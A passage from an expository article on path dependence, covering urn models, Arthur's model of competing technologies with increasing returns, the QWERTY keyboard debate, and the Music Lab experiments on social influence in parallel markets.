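to gain infinitely many balls. With squared counts this sum is about 1.64, so each clock rings infinitely often within a finite time. The two clocks run independently and almost surely don't reach that point together. Whichever colour gets there first has by then received every draw after some stage, and the other colour has stopped at a finite number.

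Under Rubin's condition, if the sum of the reciprocals of the weights is finite, one colour is certain to gain a monopoly, taking all but finitely many draws. If the sum is infinite, both colours keep being drawn for ever. For weights of the form *k*^*a*, the dividing line is *a* = 1, which is the Pólya urn. Just above that line, monopoly is certain but can take a very long time. With *a* = 1.1, the sum is about 10.6, and the chance that every draw after the first repeats its colour is less than one in ten thousand.

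Franchini distinguishes dominance, in which one color's share tends to 1, from permanent fixation, or monopoly, in which only that color is added from some point on. Dominance does not imply fixation. Suppose each red ball counts double, so that the weights are 2*r* and *w*. Red's share approaches 1 in every run, as it does when red cells divide faster than white ones. But white balls keep arriving, because the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + … is infinite, as is the corresponding sum for white. The number of white balls grows roughly like the square root of the total, so an urn of a million balls contains on the order of a thousand white ones.

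With squared counts, the probability of a sequence also depends on the order of its colours, so the urn can no longer be mistaken for a coin with a hidden bias, as a Pólya urn can. From one ball of each colour, the order red-red-white has probability 1/2 × 4/5 × 1/10 = 0.04, while red-white-red has probability 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.05. Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1985), in *Exchangeable Urn Processes*, proved that the Pólya rule is the only one in their class that makes such orders equally likely, apart from rules that produce independent draws or give every ball the same colour. Under any other feedback rule in that class, the order of the colours can be evidence of reinforcement, so an observer can sometimes detect it from a single run.

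### Steps that do not shrink

In all these urns the thousandth ball moves the share much less than the tenth. Now suppose that the newest event always counts for the same fraction η of the total, and that older events fade in proportion. The new share is

*x*′ = (1 − η)*x* + η*B*,

where *B* is 1 with probability *x* and 0 otherwise. With η = 0.1, a share of 0.5 moves to 0.55 or 0.45, however many events have come before.

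The feedback rule is still the Pólya rule, and the expected next share is (1 − η)*x* + η*x* = *x*. The share is therefore a martingale between 0 and 1, and it converges with probability one. It can't converge to a value between them, such as 0.7, because with η = 0.1 every step from there moves it up by 0.03 or down by 0.07. Steps are almost always tiny only near 0 and 1, so the share must converge to one of those two. Since its expected value never changes, it converges to 1 with probability equal to the starting share. A process that starts at 0.7 therefore approaches 1 in about seven runs out of ten and 0 in the rest.

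A short calculation shows why the urn escapes this fate. A step of size η reduces the expected value of *x*(1 − *x*) by the factor 1 − η². If η stays constant, repeated multiplication drives this quantity to zero, which forces the share to an extreme. It halves about every 69 steps at η = 0.1 and about every 6,900 steps at η = 0.01. In an urn that starts with one ball of each colour, the steps have sizes 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, and the product of the factors is

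(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)(1 − 1/25)… = 2/3.

The average of *x*(1 − *x*) thus falls from 1/4 to a limit of 1/6, its value under the uniform distribution. The Pólya urn ends at a random intermediate share because the squares of its step sizes have a finite sum. If each new event always had the same influence, the same feedback would drive the share to 0 or 1.

Constant steps also keep the share from ever settling when the attractors lie strictly between 0 and 1. Under the majority rule with *p* = 0.9 and η = 0.1, six whites in a row are enough to carry the share of red from 0.854 to below one half, and the chance that the next six draws are all white is about one in 1,500. So the majority color keeps changing. Smaller steps make each change much rarer but never impossible, and an observer who saw only one long period with the same majority could easily mistake it for a permanent outcome.

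### A weak pull towards a known end point

Return to the ordinary urn, where each ball counts equally, and add a slight pull towards a target share *q*:

π(*x*) = (1 − ε)*x* + ε*q*.

The next ball follows the Pólya rule with probability 1 − ε; otherwise its colour comes from a coin that lands red with probability *q*. The only fixed point is *q*, and the slope there is 1 − ε, which is below 1. The share of red is therefore certain to settle at *q*, however small ε is.

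The expected change in the share is −ε(*x* − *q*)/(*n* + 1), so each draw multiplies the expected deviation from *q* by 1 − ε/(*n* + 1). The product of these factors shrinks like *n*^(−ε). The urn must grow by a factor of 2^(1/ε) to halve the expected deviation. The table is for an urn that starts with one red ball and one white ball and has a target of 0.9.

| Strength of the pull, ε | Growth that halves the expected deviation | Average share of red after a million draws |
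|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 2^100, or about 10^30 times | 0.55 |
| 0.001 | 2^1000, or about 10^301 times | 0.505 |

At ε = 0.01, a computer making a billion draws a second would need several thousand times the age of the universe to bring the average share from 0.5 to 0.7. The individual urns look much like Pólya urns. After a million draws, their shares still have a standard deviation of about 0.25, and the early draws account for most of the differences between them.

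By Arthur's definition this process is predictable, because the error of the forecast 0.9 shrinks to zero. But for anyone who has to act on a forecast, the urn's current share of red is a better guide than the limit. If the share is 0.3 after a thousand draws, it will be around 0.34 after a million. A process can be predictable in the limit and locked in over any practical horizon. Determining which of these facts matters for a decision takes more than a proof of the limit. It requires estimating how strong the pull toward the limit is and how many more times the number of draws will double.

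An older urn, which Bernard Friedman introduced in 1949, has the same character. After each draw, the experimenter adds α balls of the drawn colour and β balls of the other colour. Pemantle remarks that many people find it counterintuitive that adding 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other still leads to an even split in the limit. Their intuition is right about anything anyone could observe, because the urn approaches an even split so slowly. The pull towards one half is 2β/(α + β), or about 0.002, so the urn must grow by a factor of about 2^500 to halve the expected deviation.

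Early luck can have a permanent effect even when an urn's final shares are certain. Zhu describes a result by the statistician David Freedman for urns in which α is more than three times β. The difference between the numbers of red and white balls grows like *n*^ρ, with ρ = (α − β)/(α + β), multiplied by a random number that differs from run to run. If the experimenter adds four balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, ρ = 0.6. The shares converge to one half because *n*^0.6 becomes small compared with *n*. But the lead keeps growing, and one colour, which an observer cannot predict, eventually stays ahead for ever.

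### Feedback that goes round in a circle

The convergence theorem applies when there are two colours and the rule depends only on the present share. The doubling blocks of red and white balls did not settle because their rule depended on how many balls had already been added. The number of colours matters because a single share moves along a line. To cycle, it would have to pass the same point in both directions, but the push at that point always has the same sign. With three colours, the shares can cycle because they are not confined to a line.

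Benaïm, Schreiber and Tarrès (2004), in *Generalized Urn Models of Evolutionary Processes*, treat a population of several types as an urn in which balls can disappear as well as arrive. They compare its shares with a smooth path that has the same average push and no noise. In an urn that gains one ball at a time, this path satisfies

d*x*/d*s* = π(*x*) − *x*,

where *x* and π(*x*) are now lists with one entry for each colour, and *s* is roughly the logarithm of the number of balls. If the population keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps, the shares follow such paths ever more closely. Some paths end at a point, but others run round a loop, and then the shares can do so too.

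Rock, paper, scissors is a simple example of this class of models. The urn starts with one ball of each type. At each step, we draw a ball, put it back, then draw a second and put it back too. We then add a new ball of the winning type, or of the shared type if the two match. If *R*, *P* and *S* are the shares of rock, paper and scissors, the new ball is rock with probability *R*² + 2*RS*, which equals rock's current share plus *R*(*S* − *P*). Rock's share therefore tends to grow when scissors outnumber paper. More rock then favours paper, and more paper favours scissors.

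The even split is the only fixed point with all three types present, but the shares need not converge to it. The product of the three counts divided by *N*(*N* + 1)(*N* + 2), where *N* is the number of balls, is a martingale, because each draw multiplies both the expected product and the divisor by (*N* + 3)/*N*. It therefore converges, and the product of the shares, *RPS*, converges to the same random limit. That limit has an average of 1/60, while an even split would require 1/27. With positive probability the limit lies strictly between 0 and 1/27, and the shares then cycle around a loop forever. Chance determines the size of the loop, much as it determines the limiting share in a Pólya urn.

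Although the shares circle endlessly, Benaïm and colleagues prove that their long-run averages converge to the even split if the population keeps growing and no share gets arbitrarily close to zero. These averages weight each draw by one over the number of balls. A forecaster could therefore predict the average share of rock, but not whether rock would be common or rare at a given distant time.

The loops are slow because each draw changes the shares less as the urn grows. A small loop around the even split takes one turn while the urn grows by a factor of about 53,000, and larger loops take longer. An urn that grows from three balls to a million can complete little more than one turn. Someone watching it grow from 100,000 balls to 110,000 would see less than a hundredth of a turn and could easily conclude that the shares had settled.

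## Arthur's model of competing technologies

Arthur derived his feedback rule from the choices of people who each take the better of two options, whereas anyone who sets up an urn stipulates the rule. The economist Alfred Marshall had recognised in 1890 that when several firms all enjoy increasing returns, one that gets a good start can take the market, but his theory could not identify which firm would win. In *Increasing Returns*, a short note on his own work, Arthur recounts that he addressed this problem by treating the build-up of a market as a process subject to random events. Four leading journals rejected the paper, which the Austrian research institute IIASA had issued as a working paper in 1983. According to IIASA, publication took six years and 14 rewrites.

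### Two technologies and two types of adopter

Every agent in the model owns an obsolete machine and keeps it until it breaks. The agent must then replace it at once with technology A or technology B, and keeps the new machine for good. Half the agents are R-agents, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-agents, who naturally prefer B, but both types also care how many people have already chosen each technology. In the table, n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters of A and B.

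| Agent | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Example: A | Example: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B | 10 + 0.5·n_A | 8 + 0.5·n_B |
| S | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B | 8 + 0.5·n_A | 9 + 0.5·n_B |

The numbers r and s measure how much each earlier adopter adds to the payoff. Returns are increasing if r and s are positive, diminishing if they are negative, and constant if they are zero.

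The observer knows all these payoffs but not when each machine will break, so to her the next agent is equally likely to be an R or an S. The "small events" of the model are therefore whatever makes one machine wear out before another.

The model makes three simplifying assumptions. Agents can't wait for a technology to improve. Each machine's design is fixed when it is bought, so later adopters don't affect its owner. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win the market.

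Suppose the first five agents in the example are R, S, R, R and R. All five choose their favourite, which leaves four users of A and one of B. If the sixth agent is an S, she gets 8 + 2 = 10 from A and 9 + 0.5 = 9.5 from B. She takes A, although she would have chosen B in an empty market, and the next S-agent has even more reason to do the same.

### The lead as a random walk

The choices depend only on A's lead, n_A − n_B. An S-agent switches to A when 8 + 0.5·n_A exceeds 9 + 0.5·n_B, which requires a lead above 2, and therefore at least 3, since the lead is a whole number. An R-agent switches to B when B is more than 4 ahead, so B must lead by at least 5.

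Until A leads by 3 or B leads by 5, R-agents choose A and S-agents choose B. A's lead therefore rises or falls by one with equal probability, which makes it a *random walk*. Once either technology reaches its threshold, both types choose it and its lead can only grow. The two thresholds are called *absorbing barriers* because the walk can't come back from either.

The walk is certain to reach one of the two barriers. From any lead between them, seven R-agents in a row are enough to lock in A, and an endless queue will eventually contain such a run, so the contest ends by then, if not sooner. Some sequences of arrivals, such as R and S alternating forever, would keep both technologies in use, but together these sequences have probability zero.

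The odds follow from the fairness of the walk. The lead starts at zero and its expected change is zero at every step, so its expected value at lock-in is also zero. If A wins with probability *p*, then

3*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 0,

which gives *p* = 5/8.

The average number of adoptions before lock-in can be calculated from the square of the lead. If the lead is *d*, the next adoption changes its square to (*d* + 1)² or (*d* − 1)² with equal probability, which gives an average of *d*² + 1. The expected square therefore grows by one with each adoption, so the average number of adoptions before lock-in equals the average squared lead at lock-in. The lead at that point is 3 with probability 5/8 and 5 with probability 3/8, so the average is 5/8 × 9 + 3/8 × 25 = 15 adoptions.

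Individual markets vary widely around this average. One in eight locks in after three adoptions, all by R-agents. Slightly more than half have locked in by the eleventh adoption, but about a third have still not locked in after the fifteenth, and 2 per cent have not after the fiftieth. Arthur notes that lock-in is somewhat less than certain when the number of agents is finite, as it would be in a market with only fifty customers.

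The order in which agents arrive can decide which technology they adopt. With three R-agents and five S-agents, for example, all eight choose A if the R-agents arrive first, because A gets three ahead, and all eight choose B if the S-agents arrive first. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, a commentary on the 1989 article, distinguishes path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions. In this example the initial conditions are the same, with no adopters in either market, and only the order of arrival differs.

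### The general formula for the odds

The same argument works for any payoffs with increasing returns. S-agents hold out for B until A's lead passes (b_S − a_S)/s, and R-agents hold out for A until B's lead passes (a_R − b_R)/r. In a fair walk, the chance of reaching one barrier first is the distance to the other barrier divided by the distance between them. Multiplying top and bottom by *rs* gives the probability that A wins:

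s(a_R − b_R) / (s(a_R − b_R) + r(b_S − a_S)).

A therefore has the better chance of winning if its supporters are more stubborn than B's, either because they strongly prefer it or because they care little about popularity. In the example, R-agents hold out against twice as large a lead as S-agents do.

The formula gives (0.5 × 2)/(0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 2/3, slightly more than 5/8. The difference arises because the formula puts the barriers at the points of indifference, leads of 2 and 4, but the lead moves in whole steps and must go one step further before anyone switches. If ties went to the leading technology, the barriers would be at 2 and 4 and the answer would be exactly 2/3. If agents settled ties by tossing a coin, it would be 0.65. The discrepancy matters only when the barriers are close.

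### Diminishing and constant returns

Now change both 0.5s in the example to −0.5, so that each earlier adopter makes a technology less attractive. This might happen if its users compete for scarce parts. R-agents turn to B when A is 5 ahead, and S-agents turn to A when B is 3 ahead. At those points both types choose whichever technology is behind, so the lead steps back towards zero. The barriers have become *reflecting*. (The payoffs eventually turn negative, but these agents can't do without a machine.)

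A's share of the first *n* adoptions is 1/2 + *d*/(2*n*), where *d* is its lead. Because *d* stays between −3 and 5, the share after a thousand adoptions is within a quarter of a percentage point of one half, whatever order the agents arrived in.

Under constant returns, R-agents always choose A, S-agents always choose B, and there are no barriers. A's share therefore approaches one half, as the share of heads does in repeated fair coin tosses.

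Arthur compares the three regimes on the properties he had defined.

| Returns to adoption | Barriers | Predictable | Flexible | Ergodic | Necessarily efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | None | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diminishing | Reflecting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing | Absorbing | No | No | No | No |

Constant returns are inflexible because every agent strictly prefers one technology, so a small enough subsidy changes no one's choice. With diminishing returns, a small tax or subsidy shifts a barrier, and the walk keeps returning to the barriers. In the example, even a tiny tax on A would make R-agents switch when A is 4 ahead instead of 5. This changes how many agents choose each technology at some later stage, although the long-run shares stay at one half.

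Increasing returns are inflexible because the winner's advantage keeps growing after lock-in. When A leads by 100, an S-agent gets 49 points more from A than from B. Bringing her back to B by reducing the value of each earlier adopter would mean cutting it from 0.5 to below 0.01. This fits the simulations in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* (Dolfsma and Leydesdorff, 2009), in which even changing the network effect by several orders of magnitude was unlikely to dislodge a winner. When the change was large enough to do so, the market tended to lock in to the other technology.

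The last column of the table concerns bad outcomes, a problem Arthur separates from randomness. Even a fully predictable outcome can be bad. Puffert reproduces Arthur's payoffs for a market of identical agents, where the first choice determines all the rest. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every ten adopters, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3 for every ten. Everyone chooses A. With ninety adopters, A's payoff is 19, but B's would have been 31.

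In the two-type example, chance can lock the market in to the technology with the lower average payoff. Once a technology has taken the market, adopters gain the same amount from its popularity whether it is A or B, so only the starting payoffs differ. These average 9 for A and 8.5 for B across the two types. When the market locks in to B, which happens in three runs out of eight, adopters therefore receive half a point less on average than they would have with A.

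### Knowing the odds without knowing the winner

In the increasing-returns example, the observer knows the odds before the first machine breaks but can't predict the winner. A's final share will be either 100 per cent or zero, with an expected value of 62.5 per cent. If she forecasts 62.5 per cent, she will be wrong by either 37.5 or 62.5 percentage points. If she forecasts 100 per cent, she will be exactly right five times in eight and completely wrong the other three. She can't improve her forecast by learning more about the payoffs, because she already knows them all.

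An observer can improve her forecast by watching the adoptions. When A's lead is *d*, its chance of winning is (*d* + 5)/8, so each adoption changes that chance by one eighth until it reaches 0 or 1. An R-agent who arrives first raises A's chance from 5/8 to 6/8, and one who arrives fortieth raises it by the same amount if the market is still open. In a Pólya urn the early draws have the most influence on the final share, whereas in Arthur's market every adoption before lock-in changes the chances equally and later ones have no effect.

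Lock-in in Arthur's model also happens at a definite moment. In the example, an observer can be sure that a monopoly has begun as soon as A's lead reaches 3. She can never be sure of this in the urn, even with squared counts, because the losing colour always has some chance on the next draw. Unlike the Pólya urn, Arthur's market with steadily increasing returns always ends in monopoly.

If both technologies start with the same number of adopters, that number does not affect either one's chance of winning, because it adds the same amount to both payoffs. Suppose each starts with a million. In a Pólya urn, this much starting weight would hold the share very close to one half. In Arthur's model, A still wins with probability 5/8, after 15 further adoptions on average. Its share is then barely above 50 per cent, and it needs about eight million more adoptions to reach 90 per cent. Market shares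 can therefore remain almost even long after the winner is decided.

### Weak returns and unequal numbers

Lock-in takes longer on average when increasing returns are weaker. If each earlier adopter adds less to the payoff, the barriers are further from the starting point, and the average wait is the product of those distances. Lock-in is still certain, but it may take impractically long.

Arthur says that the same qualitative results hold when the two types are not equally common, except that the walk then drifts towards one barrier. An online appendix, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, gives A's probability of winning the worked example in this case as (1 − *q*⁵)/(1 − *q*⁸), where *q* is the number of S-agents who arrive for each R-agent. For equal numbers, the appendix mistakenly gives B's probability as A's. The next table keeps the natural preferences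 of the example and varies only the value of each earlier adopter.

| Points added by each earlier adopter | Leads at which A and B lock in | Average wait with equal numbers | A's chance with equal numbers | A's chance if 51% of arrivals are R-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 and 5 | 15 adoptions | 62.5% | 66% |
| 0.05 | 21 and 41 | 861 adoptions | 66.1% | 88% |
| 0.005 | 201 and 401 | 80,601 adoptions | 66.6% | over 99.9999% |

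When returns are strong, a few arrivals decide the market before a slight majority of R-agents can have much effect. Weak returns make the walk so long that the majority's preferred technology almost always wins. None of these markets is predictable by Arthur's definition, since B always has some chance, but an observer who knew that 51 per cent of arrivals were R-agents could confidently name the winner in the bottom row. Small events decide the outcome only if returns are strong enough to amplify them before they average out.

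### When both technologies survive

Lock-in is certain in the basic model because the benefit of choosing a popular technology can grow without limit while adopters' natural preferences stay fixed. Arthur points out that this benefit may level off, for example when engineers have learned all they can from experience with a technology. The market then resembles one with constant returns, and both technologies can survive.

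Suppose that in the worked example each technology's first ten adopters add half a point each and later ones add nothing. If A gets three adopters ahead early, it still takes the whole market. But if A reaches six adopters and B eight before either has locked in, neither can gain enough of an advantage to win over the other's supporters. From then on all agents follow their natural preferences, and the shares approach one half. This happens in about 31 per cent of runs. Each technology's share can now approach 0, 1/2 or 1, so the observer can no longer be sure even that there will be a monopoly.

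Both technologies can also survive when returns never level off. The barriers stay fixed as long as agents switch at the same numerical lead however large the market grows. Under other payoff rules, the lead needed to make them switch grows with the market, and the walk may never reach it. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest swings of a fair random walk grow roughly like √(2*n* ln ln *n*), which is about 2,300 after a million steps. Arthur notes that switching is certain only if the barriers eventually stay within that range.

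For example, suppose each doubling of a technology's adopters adds one point to its payoff, and each type's natural preference is also worth one point. An S-agent then switches to A only if A has more than twice as many adopters as B, which requires a lead of more than a third of all adoptions so far. In a market that starts with one adopter of each technology, two agents of the same type in a row are enough to cause lock-in, so at least half of such markets end in monopoly. In a market that starts with ten of each, the chance that either technology ever gets that far ahead is less than 2 per cent. The number of initial adopters made no difference to the odds in the linear model, but it largely determines them here.

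Economists have often attributed near-monopolies to unlimited increasing returns. *Competing Technologies, International Diffusion and the Rate of Convergence* (Bassanini and Dosi, 1998) objects that this explanation generally rests on a misreading of Arthur, because unlimited increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for a monopoly. The two examples above support this objection. Returns that stop increasing at ten adopters still produce a monopoly in 69 per cent of runs, while returns that keep increasing with each doubling of adopters may fail to produce one. *Competing Technologies, Technological Monopolies and the Rate of Convergence*, by the same economists, concludes that the long-run pattern depends on how strong the returns are relative to the differences among adopters.

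Arthur had already suspected that such differences matter. If every agent has a different preference, agents switch gradually as one technology's lead grows, instead of all at once at the hard barriers. There may then be no single adoption that marks the moment of lock-in. In a footnote he adds that whether one technology excludes the other seems to depend crucially on how closely the agents' preferences are correlated.

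Expectations have the opposite effect and can make lock-in more likely. In the basic model agents look only at past adoptions, but someone choosing between rival standards also has reason to care what later adopters will do. If the first S-agent in the worked example expects the next three agents to choose A, and counts them in her payoff, she expects 9.5 from A and 9 from B. She therefore chooses A even though it has no users yet, and her choice gives others a reason to expect further adoptions of A. In 1983 Arthur thought it likely that beliefs with very little basis could be self-fulfilling in this way. By the 1989 article he had concluded that even rational expectations about later agents' choices can make a market more prone to lock-in.

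## What happens when history is rerun

In a real market, an observer usually sees only which technology won. That single result can't show whether chance decided the outcome or something unnoticed at the start made it inevitable, just as a single run of draws can't show whether it came from a Pólya urn or a coin with a hidden bias.

Rerunning the process from the same start can show that different winners are possible, but it may take several runs. In Arthur's worked example, two runs have the same winner 53 per cent of the time, while eight runs all have the same winner only about 2 per cent of the time. If an outcome has a 10 per cent chance in each run, eight runs will still miss it 43 per cent of the time.

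Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) explained in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* that they ran an experiment because they needed to observe several histories. Models of social influence predict how much histories will differ from one another, but outside the laboratory we observe only one. By then, economists had spent two decades arguing over a single history, that of the typewriter keyboard.

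### The QWERTY keyboard

David's 1985 article made the QWERTY keyboard a famous example of path dependence. Puffert writes that QWERTY's designers arranged the keys partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming, and that this typewriter soon went out of use. Other early keyboards were designed more directly for fast typing. David argues that QWERTY beat them largely because typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on it first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave people more reason to learn QWERTY. The Dvorak keyboard appeared in the 1930s but never gained more than a small foothold, although experiments seemed to show that it was much better.

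Liebowitz and Margolis attacked those experiments in 1990. They showed that the claims of a dramatic advantage rested on dubious tests, and that the tests they trusted more implied that retraining typists could never recover its cost. The ergonomic studies they cited put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most, though Puffert reports an estimate of about 10 per cent from the ergonomist Donald Norman. They also pointed out that typists using other keyboards had won well-known speed contests, which undermines the popular story that QWERTY succeeded because it won one.

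Puffert objects that this does not address David's main mechanism, because David's argument concerned who taught touch typing and on which keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis replied only that manufacturers could have trained typists on rival keyboards, and gave no evidence that any did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant. They also inferred from the fierce competition between manufacturers that QWERTY must have been the most effective system available, which is plausible, but the evidence is again indirect. If they are right, a well-informed observer in the 1880s might have predicted the winner, but if David is right, the observer would also have needed to know what the typing schools would do. The question remains open because history cannot be rerun with the schools starting on a different keyboard.

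### Inefficient or unpredictable?

In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis divided path dependence into three degrees. In the first, early events affect the outcome but don't make it less efficient, as when a country ends up driving on the left. In the second, the outcome is worse than an alternative, but people could not have foreseen this, or switching would cost more than it is worth. In the third, a better outcome was available at a worthwhile cost and people still failed to reach it. Liebowitz and Margolis counted only the third degree as a market failure and held that nobody had demonstrated a real example.

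Puffert's best candidate is the small coal wagon that British railways used until after the Second World War. One historian estimated that replacing the wagons and related equipment would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. But replacing them required changing who owned the wagons and how the law protected the owners, and nobody has worked out whether those changes would have been worth the cost. Even this case may therefore belong to the second degree.

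The theoretical half of the critique is also about efficiency. In Arthur's market of identical buyers, everyone chooses A, although B would eventually have given them far higher payoffs. Liebowitz and Margolis answer that an owner of B would see an opportunity. If the payoffs rise evenly, the owner could win the first twenty buyers with subsidies worth about 63 points in total. After that, B would be worth more than an A that nobody else uses, and the owner could raise the price to recover the money. This would cure the inefficiency, but the market is predictable with or without the subsidies, because they only switch everyone's choice from A to B.

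Liebowitz and Margolis connect the two questions, describing standard economics as a model of rational behaviour that leads to "efficient, and therefore predictable, outcomes". This inference holds only if one outcome is clearly the best, people can recognise it in time, and somebody can profit by steering others towards it. When two options are about equally good, either outcome is efficient, so we can't use efficiency to predict which will occur. Their evidence on keyboards slightly supports the case for unpredictability. If QWERTY's early rivals differed from it in quality by as little as Liebowitz and Margolis think Dvorak does, quality would have had little effect on which keyboard won.

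The claim about unpredictability therefore remains possible after the critique, but historical cases can do little to confirm it. The closest thing to a rerun among Puffert's examples is the width of railway track. George Stephenson took the gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches from a mining tramway where he had worked, while his rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester contract proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Different regions started with different gauges, and neighbouring lines copied them. North America had six gauges in widespread use by the 1870s. But the regions also differed in terrain, when they built their railways and which engineers they hired. Franchini distinguishes lasting differences between systems that follow different rules from chance differences between runs of the same rule. Railway history mixes the two, but an experimenter can separate them by giving every run the same start.

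### Eight parallel music markets

Salganik and colleagues built a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download them for free. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part, most of them recruited from a site for American teenagers and young adults. The researchers excluded bands that toured widely or already had a large following online. Neither a student-radio DJ nor the recruiting site's music editor recognised any of the names.

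The website randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent condition, in which they saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest equally among eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so the worlds were eight runs of the same process with the same songs and the same kind of audience.

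Each of the two experiments had about 7,000 participants. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore. According to the supplement by Salganik and colleagues, each world had about 700 visitors. The median visitor listened to one song and downloaded none, but others listened to and downloaded many more, and a world in the first experiment had about 830 downloads, an average of 17 per song.

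The researchers measured a song's success by its share of all the downloads in its world. To measure inequality, they used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 when one song has all the downloads. To measure a song's unpredictability, they averaged the difference in its share between two worlds over all 28 pairs of the eight worlds. They then averaged the result over all 48 songs. If a song took 2, 4 and 9 per cent of the downloads in three worlds, for example, the differences would be 2, 5 and 7 points, and its unpredictability would be 4.7 points.

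Two groups of 700 people would differ a little even if nobody could see anyone else's choices. To estimate how much, the researchers randomly split the independent group into halves of about 700, and repeated the split 1,000 times.

In both experiments, popularity was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent condition, with popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less so. The worlds also differed from one another more than the random halves did. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. The comparison between experiments is less secure than the others, because the share of women rose from 36 to 74 per cent from the first to the second. The researchers doubt that this mattered much, and it can't explain the differences between worlds within an experiment, since the website assigned visitors to worlds at random.

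The keyboard debate lacked this kind of direct evidence. Nobody could have removed the extra variation by learning more about the songs or the audience, because both were the same in every world. Visitors to any one world would have seen a few clear hits and might well have credited them to the music. Salganik and colleagues remark that the more people know about each other's choices, the more they seem to agree, and the more predictable success looks afterwards.

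### How far quality limited the outcomes

The independent condition also provided a measure of quality: a song's share of downloads among people who chose on their own. Quality here means appeal to this audience, not critical merit. Better songs did better on average. The best never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs varied most in their share of downloads, while songs of medium quality varied most in rank.

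These results are a better basis for forecasting ranks than shares. Van de Rijt (2019) noticed in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* that the same song was the most popular in seven of the second experiment's eight worlds. Someone who had watched a few of those worlds would have had a good chance of naming the winner in the next.

He also divided the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's rankings with those in the independent condition. In the first experiment, the correlation rose in all eight worlds, from 0.57–0.69 in the earlier half to 0.73–0.81 in the later. Samples of the same size from the independent condition reached 0.79 in the later half, so by then the rankings in the worlds reflected quality about as closely as those of independent listeners did. In the second experiment, the correlation rose in seven worlds and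 fell in one.

Van de Rijt suggests that early visitors, facing 48 unknown songs, tried only a few and often missed the good ones. Later visitors started with the popular songs, which tended to be better, so the download counts helped them find good music.

Salganik and colleagues had reported that their measure of unpredictability stayed fairly stable as visitors accumulated, and concluded that a longer experiment would probably have given similar results. Both findings can be true, because a song's share of downloads can be unpredictable even when its rank is predictable. A song that takes 8 per cent of downloads in one world and 16 per cent in another may come first in both. Van de Rijt accepts that social influence exaggerates differences in popularity by unpredictable amounts, but denies that it usually puts a worse option permanently ahead of a better one. The Music Lab experiment ended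 too early to show whether the rankings in its worlds would fully agree.

### Why an undeserved lead can fade

An undeserved lead can last only if social influence is strong enough to reproduce it. This means the urn function must reach the diagonal at a share above one half.

In van de Rijt's example, only 15 per cent of people would choose A on their own, but by accident 95 per cent of the first few do. If the proportion of newcomers choosing A is halfway between 15 per cent and A's current share, 55 per cent of them choose it at first, and 45 per cent do once its share has dropped to 75 per cent. Popularity always helps A, but its share still falls back to 15 per cent.

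Van de Rijt collected results from earlier experiments in which people saw strong support for an option that was no better than the alternative, or was clearly worse.

| Option with false or accidental support | Support that people saw | People who then chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly wrong answer about the length of a line | 100% | 37% |
| The same, after one person had answered correctly | 87.5% | 9% |
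| Wrong guess about which of two urns a ball came from | 90% | 77% |
| The same, with a smaller majority | 64% | 57% |
| Petition with over a million signatures, against one with under 100 | 99% | 52% |
| One of two glasses of the same wine | 100% | 66% |
| Wine tainted with vinegar, against untainted wine | 88% | 17% |

In every row, the response is smaller than the support that produced it. The first row comes from Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, which textbooks often cite as proof of the power of conformity. The experiments show that a unanimous group can lead many people into an obvious error, but the error could not last in a population that responded this way.

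Most of these experiments measured only one round of responses, so van de Rijt ran one long enough to follow the whole process. He asked 5,068 people to make seven choices between pairs of pictures, song fragments, election candidates and similar items. When people couldn't see what others had chosen, between 31 and 41 per cent chose the less appealing option in each pair. He then gave that option a false lead by starting its counter at more than 100 and its rival's at 7 to 9, so that it appeared to have about 93 per cent of the choices. About half of the first 100 people to see the counters chose it. Somewhat fewer of the next 100 did, and in all seven cases the more appealing option eventually took the lead.

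The false lead may still have affected the margin of victory. When both counters started at zero, 23.5 per cent of people chose the less appealing of two environmental proposals, compared with 35.5 per cent in the run with the false lead. For the other six pairs, the difference between runs was no more than about five percentage points.

An earlier experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity ranking of their 48 songs partway through, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most popular. The experiment had 12,207 participants, and for most songs the false ranking was a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which false popularity became real. Van de Rijt reanalysed the 20 pairs of songs in which the swap had put the worse song ahead, and found that its advantage shrank in every pair. A false lead can therefore win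 a song many extra downloads even while the lead is disappearing. In both worlds with swapped rankings, the later half of participants already downloaded the best song more than the worst, although in one world the difference was only 75 to 74.

### A jump at the halfway mark

Other researchers did find undeserved leads that lasted. In an experiment published in 2019, Macy and colleagues divided Democrats and Republicans among eight parallel worlds and asked whether they agreed with 20 statements on social issues. Participants learned only which party had supported each statement more so far. For 19 of the statements, the party naturally less inclined to agree ended up supporting it more in at least one world. In 2021, Frey and van de Rijt found such reversals on some quiz questions but not on others.

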